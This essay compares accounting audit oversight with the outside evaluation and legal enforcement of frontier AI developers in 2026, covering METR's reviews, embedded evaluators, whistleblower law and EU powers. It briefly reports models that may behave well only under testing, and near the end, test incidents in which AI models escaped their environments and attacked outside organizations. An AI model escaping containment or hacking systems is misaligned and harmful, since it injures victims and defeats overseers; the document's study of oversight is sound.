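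The company still pays its auditor. The Act gave the hiring decision to a committee of directors independent of management, but the audit firm can still lose the client. Changing the partner in charge of the audit does not alter this, because the firm still wants to keep the client. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not do so. Gujarat already had such a rule for its pollution auditors, and the false reports there suggest that requiring companies to change firms would not have been enough by itself.

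The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. A levy on public companies and stockbrokers funds the board, and audit firms cannot choose their inspectors. In 2025 it inspected 143 firms and reviewed parts of 780 public company audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and more than 800 audits (PCAOB, 2025, *Staff update 2024 inspection activities spotlight*).

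PCAOB inspectors record a serious deficiency when an auditor approved a company's accounts, or its internal financial controls, without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the pollution again, while the PCAOB mainly checks whether the auditor did enough work to justify its opinion.

The table shows the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency. The figures for individual firms come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). Those for all firms come from Jha and, for 2023, from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

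| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the value of the American stock market. Inspectors largely choose audits that look risky, so these rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are. But they show that auditors still often did too little work more than twenty years after the reform. The Big Four's combined rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022, then fell to 8 per cent in 2025, so most of the fall only reversed an earlier decline in quality.

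### Better audits or gentler inspections?

EY credits its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a law blog, asks whether the inspectors became more lenient instead. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent in 2025, but it was 8 per cent. The post puts the odds that the fall from 20 per cent was due to chance alone at one in 14,000.

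The PCAOB was under political pressure at the time. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its board members. Canadian Accountant reports cuts of nine per cent to its budget and about five per cent to its staff. The PCAOB's penalties against auditors fell by half in 2025, to around $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

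Audit firms can privately challenge the PCAOB's draft findings before it publishes them. The PCAOB dated its reports on the Big Four the same day in 2025, but spread them over nine weeks in 2026. The blogger suspects that some firms persuaded the new board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation about a secret process.

Some evidence points the other way. Preliminary results had already shown an improvement in 2025, before the new chairman took office in February 2026. Rates also fell at small American firms, from 53 to 32 per cent, so the improvement was not limited to firms with political influence. They rose from 24 to 26 per cent at foreign firms in the big global networks, which suggests that inspectors had not become more lenient with everyone. None of this rules out special treatment for the Big Four.

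A fall in the deficiency rate could therefore mean that auditors had improved or that inspectors had overlooked more. Gujarat's control group let researchers separate the reform's effect from other changes, but the United States has no comparable group of large audit firms that are not inspected. The number of companies that later have to correct their published accounts would provide a separate but slower check, and the draft findings would provide a quicker one. The PCAOB cannot normally publish those findings, but audit firms may show them to their clients' audit committees, and the blog post urges the committees to ask which findings disappeared and why.

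## Outside checks on AI developers in 2026

The United States does not yet have a body that oversees the firms that audit AI developers in the way the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees accounting firms. The PCAOB can inspect an accounting firm's work and punish the firm for doing too little. The largest AI developers are only now hiring auditors, and for the most part developers decide who checks them, who pays for it and what the evaluator may see.

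### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. xAI belongs to SpaceX, and the White House now refers to it by that name. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up for frontier models, the most capable AI models.

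Each company needs controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. These should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop the model from breaking into other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

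The company chooses its own auditor and will normally pay the bill. Mascellino mentions no rule about what the auditor may see. The auditor reports to the board committee, whose members are independent of the managers but still have a duty to the company. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the committee should make sure the company fixes it. Mascellino describes no duty to publish the finding or tell the government about it, and no penalty for a company that ignores it. The European Union can fine developers under its own law, but the accord created no new legal requirements in the United States.

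Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Competitors have a reason to expose one another's failures and the skills to find them. Google's researchers could test a released OpenAI model as well as most auditors could. But they cannot examine OpenAI's unreleased models or internal controls, and OpenAI's auditor will report to OpenAI's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The meetings could help them learn from one another's mistakes, but a company that works closely with its competitors may hesitate to accuse them in public, especially of a weakness it shares.

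The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the White House published the dates below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for building technical safeguards |
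| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that it is keeping its commitments |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can keep its December promise just by signing a contract. The company must also hire the auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply. If the auditor helps write those standards during that month, it will later be judging its own advice.

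### What audit firms say is missing

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, gives a similar example of an evaluator that helps to design a developer's safety controls and then reports favourably on them. She argues that the accord has a serious gap because it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could both keep their promise even if one audit was thorough and the other superficial.

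Desai also warns that an evaluator might agree to test only a few controls, find that they work and issue a good report, which customers then take as approval of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start, publish what they left out and submit their work to an independent quality review.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would gain customers if developers had to use accredited firms. Her criticism holds up anyway, since readers can check whether the definitions are in the accord. Her remedy needs more caution, because accreditation could keep out not only incompetent auditors but also small research groups that know a great deal about AI models and have never certified anything.

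In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at another firm, A-LIGN, also asks for rules, partly so that careful auditors don't lose business to careless ones. The request is self-interested too, but the cut-price pollution audits in Gujarat showed that the danger is real.

### A plan for private auditing

In January 2026, eight months before the accord, 48 researchers published a much more detailed plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. The auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended model behaviour, theft of the model or of users' data, and wider social harm such as addiction. They would examine the whole company as well as its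 products, because a model can do damage inside a company before its release.

The plan has four levels of assurance, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, where the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and looks at the company more broadly. At level 4 the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so even a good audit in 2026 leaves a dishonest developer some room to mislead the auditor.

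Auditors would have secure access to models' inner workings, training processes, and the company's records of its computing use and decisions, and could interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, the executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or an edited version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

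An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Each report would therefore list the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings would lapse automatically when an assumption no longer held. Auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident, and automated tests would run between visits.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would face a waiting period. Brundage and colleagues treat auditors' pay as an unsolved problem and call for urgent work on ways to pay them that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

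They want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would fill much of the gap Desai describes. But, as with the PCAOB, a government that disliked tough inspections could replace the people in charge of them.

### The case for private evaluators

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, because they do not want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, staff and agility. This is a good argument. Few people know how to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, or has learned to behave well only when someone is testing it. Most of them work for developers, universities or private evaluators. A government agency would have to recruit them on civil-service pay, which is usually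 far below what a leading developer offers, while a private auditor can pay more.

A developer may release several models while an agency consults on a new rule, but a private evaluator that discovers a better test can use it the next day. Several evaluators can try different methods at once, so the public does not have to depend on one agency's judgement. Developers may also be more willing to share secrets with a private firm under contract than with a government that could later leak them, publish them or use them in a prosecution.

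If developers keep information about a model private and nobody outside can inspect it, the public has to rely on what the company says. Publishing everything would not replace outside inspection, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, and most readers could not interpret the rest without expert help.

These arguments support using private experts, but not letting developers choose them or control their pay. A public body could assign private auditors to developers and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. The auditors would still be experts, and they could still work fast and earn a good salary.

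Many of the people who wrote the plan would benefit from a larger audit market. They include staff from the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and from a company that certifies and insures AI systems. But they are also among the few people who have tried to evaluate frontier models from outside, so the plan would probably have been worse without them.

### Evaluators inside the company

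By September 2026 several heads of AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with about the same access as an employee. Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the staff. An auditor who receives only a finished report cannot do these things.

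On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI, published an open letter on the terms evaluators need. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions.

| Subject | What the signatories want |
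|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or control by a frontier developer, no other significant business with one, and no payment that depends on the findings |
| Range of views | Several evaluators with different expertise, who may publish their disagreements |
| Openness | Public findings and terms of access, direct contact with the board, and redactions only for listed reasons, through a process with a time limit |
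| Protection | No retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits or loss of funding |
| Access | The same systems, data and offices as senior staff doing similar work, and private conversations with employees |

A ban on pay that depends on the findings would prevent an evaluator from earning a bonus for proving a fault or for clearing the company. But a developer that dislikes the report can still stop paying a fixed fee the next year. The signatories therefore also want evaluators to be confident that their funding will continue after they publish bad news.

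The letter is not itself binding. Its signatories want evaluators and developers to write such conditions into enforced standards, and they give AEF-1 as an example, a written set of terms that METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, have started to use. An evaluator that adopts the same terms for every client can more easily refuse a developer that wants weaker ones. But AEF-1 cannot require a developer to give evaluators access, and a developer that finds the terms too strict can hire an evaluator that has not adopted them.

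The letter appeared on the day Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, while saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or the government. Neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it appears to fail the letter's first condition because it has other significant business with the developer it is evaluating.

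Accenture has so many other clients that it could survive without Anthropic's fees, but its Faculty team may depend on those fees much more than the parent company does. Accenture's other staff also sell AI services that rely partly on Anthropic's models, so an alarming report about those models could cost Accenture money even if Anthropic never threatened to replace the firm.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

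METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, relies on donations. In 2025 it stated on its website that it had taken no funding from AI companies, although they gave it free model access and computing credits. It sees a developer's files only with the developer's permission.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue how dangerous its own models are, and METR has reviewed several. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research. The evidence included a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was nearly useless as a guide to overall risk because of its sample and the wording of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

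In the autumn, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) returned to AI research.

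| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | AI speeding up AI research |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To block publication or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low, but the models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

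In October METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that the company had left out of the public version of the report.

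Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing any of this. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led only to small changes that did not affect their conclusions. This restraint is to Anthropic's credit, but readers could learn of it only from the published review, which they might never have seen if Anthropic had used its veto.

The November review contradicted the company more directly. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, and METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed that threshold. In an assessment published alongside the review, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that AI's help with the research probably explained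 most of the change, and said that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

Five days later, in a filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". So it did not concede METR's point, which was about models that already existed in July. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, but Anthropic may already have been reconsidering.

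### What readers could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason. If the evidence shows how to make AI research twice as fast, publishing it could increase the danger that METR was assessing.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers are much better off knowing that important evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about what it means. The board and a regulator could check that judgement if they received the full report, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

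Cotra (2026) thinks people already expect too much from evaluators, as she writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The word "audit" suggests that the company has made a clear claim and the auditor has an accepted way to check it. Cotra argues that both are usually missing when the risk is that humans will lose control of AI. Developers report their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Two honest evaluators could study the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

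Another team with the same data could repeat METR's measurement of how quickly models are improving. But METR's belief that misalignment risk was low depended on a judgement about what the models could do in the real world. Nobody can check such a judgement by rerunning a test, so readers need to see the evidence and reasoning behind it.

METR also warned in its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report that its methods would not hold up against a company trying to game the review.

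### Depending on the developer for access

On 15 October Anthropic greatly expanded METR's access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to its own employees'. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. Anthropic gave up any right to block what the team publishes. It can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

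Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares its offices with a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

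Gyges wrote this before Anthropic published the new terms and before METR's autumn reviews, which showed that METR was willing to criticize. But the point about authority still stands, because METR has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it.

An evaluator's dependence on a developer for access is harder to remedy than its dependence on the developer for fees. If Anthropic stopped paying Accenture, a donor or a government could pay for the evaluation instead. But only Anthropic can let anyone examine an unreleased Anthropic model. To secure access, METR would need a contract that Anthropic could not cancel after an unfavorable report, or a law that gave evaluators a right to access.

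Dependence on fees and dependence on access also create different temptations for evaluators. A firm that lives on fees can make more money by doing less work, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did when they invented readings. METR has little to gain from that, because its reputation, and probably its donations, depend on finding out things that others cannot. But it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that gives it access, so it might soften a criticism, accept a doubtful redaction or avoid a contentious subject. Accenture depends on Anthropic for both fees and access, so it faces both temptations.

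Outsiders would find it hard to notice if a developer punished an evaluator by giving it worse access. A company may have to explain to its board why it replaced an auditor, but it can blame slow answers or a missing set of data on a busy staff.

METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite its criticism. It published an unfavourable review in May and got more access in the autumn. But Anthropic volunteered for these reviews, and a developer that would react badly to criticism is less likely to invite METR in, so this is weak evidence about how other companies would treat it.

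Giving several evaluators the same access would reduce a developer's power over any one of them and make bribery less useful. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to several other organizations. But if SecureBio studies only biological risks and METR studies the rest, neither can check the other's findings.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who may know about problems that nobody has written down. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. A dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong.

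On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

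The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to control which information outsiders receive, and a researcher could break its rules while doing work it had asked for. Much depends on what the three shared and whether OpenAI had agreed that METR could have it.

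Whichever account is correct, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. METR can protest publicly when a developer redacts a paragraph, but it may never find out that an employee left something out. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation, and employees who help them need similar protection. A developer could start by agreeing in writing with the evaluator on what staff may discuss, and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement.

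## Enforcing AI rules by private reward or by public fine

An employee who could lose their job for reporting a fault has good reason to keep quiet. In some fields, American law tries to outweigh that fear by paying people whose evidence helps prove a violation. These payments are the closest modern equivalent of the £40 reward. The best-known scheme is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to catch suppliers cheating the Union army and strengthened in 1986.

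### Suing on the government's behalf

Suppose a nurse learns that her hospital has charged the government $10 million for treatment no patient received. She can sue the hospital on the government's behalf, which is called a qui tam suit. The court keeps the suit secret at first so that the Justice Department can investigate. The department can then take over the case, leave her to pursue it alone, or ask the court to dismiss it even if she objects.

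A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties, so the hospital would owe at least $30 million. According to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, a successful whistleblower typically receives between 15 and 30 per cent of the money. The nurse would therefore get at least $4.5 million. Her percentage would normally be higher if she won the case without the department's help.

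Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments under the Act came to more than $6.8 billion, a record, and whistleblowers' suits produced more than $5.3 billion of that. Health care accounted for $5.7 billion of the total.

The record depends on a verdict that was still under appeal when the department announced the total. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* shows that the total includes this $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a drug company. Without it, the total would be about $5.2 billion, less than the $6.1 billion of 2014. Whistleblowers received less money despite the record, according to the National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

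These totals count suits filed and money won, not suits that failed, so they cannot show how many suits were weak. The department's refusal to join a suit does not prove that the suit was bad, either. Some of the 2025 money came from suits it had declined to join, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). But a company has to pay lawyers to fight even a hopeless suit, and the number of suits grew by almost a third in one year. If the department's staff did not grow as fast, they had less time to examine each suit.

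### What the 1692 statute lacked

The False Claims Act offers far more than £40, but it also has safeguards that were missing from the statute on highway robbers.

| | False Claims Act | 1692 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Check before trial | The Justice Department investigates the claim | Nobody had to investigate the claimants |
| Stopping a bad case | The department can ask the court to dismiss it | The statute gave no official this power |
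| Size of the reward | A percentage, which depends partly on how much the whistleblower contributed | £40 for a full conviction, otherwise nothing |
| People who took part in the offence | A court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and a whistleblower convicted over it gets nothing | A robber who informed on two others could earn a pardon |
| Baseless claims | A court can make the whistleblower pay the defendant's legal costs | The statute set no penalty |

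The early investigation would have been the most useful of these against the McDaniel gang. A magistrate and a grand jury looked at a robbery case before trial, but neither had the time or the duty to ask whether the victim knew the thief-taker. A government lawyer with several months and the power to demand documents might have found out.

There are reasons besides the safeguards to expect fewer invented cases. A fraud on the government leaves invoices and payment records, which the whistleblower cannot easily forge because the government has its own copies. The defendant is also usually a business with lawyers, which can defend itself better than a porter like Joshua Kidden could.

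Because the reward grows with the government's loss, a whistleblower can still gain by letting a fraud continue, much as officers in 1818 supposedly waited for young thieves to become burglars. Some American reward programmes address this by paying less to whistleblowers who delay.

An AI developer could already face a suit under the False Claims Act if it sold a model to a federal agency and lied about safety tests that the contract required. The Justice Department uses the Act against contractors that knowingly break cybersecurity rules. But because the Act protects public money, it would not apply to a developer that endangered the public without defrauding the government.

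### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Congress could pay whistleblowers for information about AI without letting them bring cases themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission already does this for financial misconduct. It decides whether to act on a tip, and pays the informant only if the case succeeds. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million.

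In 2014, Britain's financial regulators rejected the idea of paying whistleblowers. They doubted the quality of the tips and worried that people in the markets would entrap one another for the money, as some thief-takers had done. Lockhart argues in *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* that a well-designed programme can guard against this by requiring informants to swear to their evidence under penalty of perjury, refusing them immunity, and setting their percentage partly by their own role in the wrongdoing. She finds that rewards have led more insiders to come forward in the United States and Canada, but concedes that the research is young and relies heavily on American data and on experiments.

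The main federal proposal for AI whistleblowers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect them from retaliation but would not pay them a reward. Senator Chuck Grassley, who also led the effort to strengthen the False Claims Act in 1986, introduced the bill. It has supporters in both parties but is not yet law. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* calls it the strongest proposal because it would protect employees who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody had broken a law.

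Many of the worst risks from advanced AI come from conduct that is not yet illegal. A reward for proving a violation does nothing for an employee who discovers a danger that no rule covers, but protection from dismissal could still help.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could fail to protect evaluators who test frontier models under contract and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. An evaluator embedded at a developer might see as much as the staff do but have less protection for reporting it. Gitau and colleagues support the bill and want Congress to widen it.

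California has gone further than Congress. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect at the beginning of 2026, expressly protects whistleblowers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that whistleblower protections place very little burden on honest companies, because they require nothing new of developers. It also expects insiders to remain a key source even if the government gains better ways to gather information. Jonathan Wild's career supports that point, since the authorities learned most of what they knew about his business after his own people quarrelled.

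### Private suits over chatbots

Three states have passed laws that let private parties sue the operators of companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains that all three laws require operators to make certain disclosures and have a procedure for users who may harm themselves. Washington's law also restricts designs that keep people talking.

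The laws differ in what a successful claimant can get. Washington lets injured parties recover their losses, and a court can increase the award to as much as three times those losses, subject to a $25,000 cap (Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*). Oregon sets damages of $1,000 for each violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). A fault that affected 50,000 users could cost an operator $50 million if a court counted each user as a separate violation.

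| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since the start of 2026 | Protection for whistleblowers |
| California's chatbot law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Private suits, with damages set by statute |
| Washington's chatbot law | Signed in March 2026 | Private suits by injured parties |
| Oregon's chatbot law | Signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Private suits, with $1,000 for each violation |
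| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in Congress | Protection from retaliation |

None of these measures gives an outsider a share of the penalty for proving that a frontier developer broke a safety rule. A parent who sues a chatbot company over harm to a child is more like a robbed shopkeeper than a thief-taker. The closest equivalent to a thief-taker would be a law firm that looked for technical breaches and then recruited clients to sue over them.

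### The objection to "vigilante actions"

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, Goldberg and Hansen oppose new rights to sue over AI and repeat a hostile name for such suits, "vigilante actions". They argue that deciding whether to punish a company takes judgement. A state attorney general can give a developer time to correct an honest mistake, while a lawyer who keeps part of the penalty has a reason to sue anyway.

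Their evidence comes from other laws, such as the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which lets a person claim up to $1,500 for each unwanted call or text, whether or not it did any harm. Lawyers filed 2,788 cases under the Act in 2024, 67 per cent more than in 2023. One jury's verdict led to an award of more than $925 million against the company ViSalus. An appeals court agreed that the company was liable but ordered a review of whether such a large sum was constitutional.

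One woman filed more than 600 suits in five years against hotels where she did not plan to stay, alleging that their websites failed to meet disability law. Small businesses often settle such claims because a defence would cost more. A company that settles pays whether or not it broke the law, so the claimant may not need much proof.

These examples do not show that paid enforcers usually invent violations. The hotels' websites may well have broken the law, and a rise in suits over phone calls could reflect a rise in unwanted calls. Goldberg and Hansen say that lawyers sometimes sue over violations that never happened, but they do not estimate how often, and they complain mainly about real breaches that hurt nobody. Some AI safety rules exist to prevent disasters, so breaking one can matter a great deal even when nobody is hurt.

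Federal courts already turn away claimants who cannot show a concrete injury, although state courts need not. Goldberg and Hansen do not object to suits by people who have suffered harm, but they think existing law is enough for them. Supporters of the new laws can reply that proving an injury under a general consumer law may be slow and expensive, particularly for a family suing a large technology company. Washington's requirement that claimants be injured answers much of Goldberg and Hansen's objection, while a fixed payment for each violation is more open to it.

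### The European Commission's powers

The European Union relies mainly on public enforcement. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

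*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The European Commission can demand the same access that a developer's own employees have, including access to a model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). METR has similar access at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from learning which tests to prepare for, but it also removes a record that might help to catch someone stealing the model. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, had asked for better protection of models, stronger rights of defence and more legal certainty in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). The final rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols, but the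 risk of theft grows with every additional person who can access the weights.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, let it see the documents behind them and give it at least 21 days to answer. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer therefore gets a much better chance to answer the evidence than most prisoners had at the Old Bailey, and no official earns a share of the fine.

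When the danger is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the initial evidence points to a breach. Its full powers over models on sale before August 2025 begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the research exemption

The first cases will probably involve two incidents from the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

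Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

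By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a strong legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no power to punish the companies. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

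The argument that the test was work done before release may depend on which models were involved. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of OpenAI's was its flagship, Sol. The argument would be harder to make if OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, and stronger for a model that no customer had used.

If the lawyers are right, the exemption leaves a serious gap. The attack on Hugging Face was real, whatever stage of development the attacking model had reached. An embedded evaluator can examine an unreleased model with the developer's permission, while the public authority might have to wait until it goes on sale.

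### Staff and contractors

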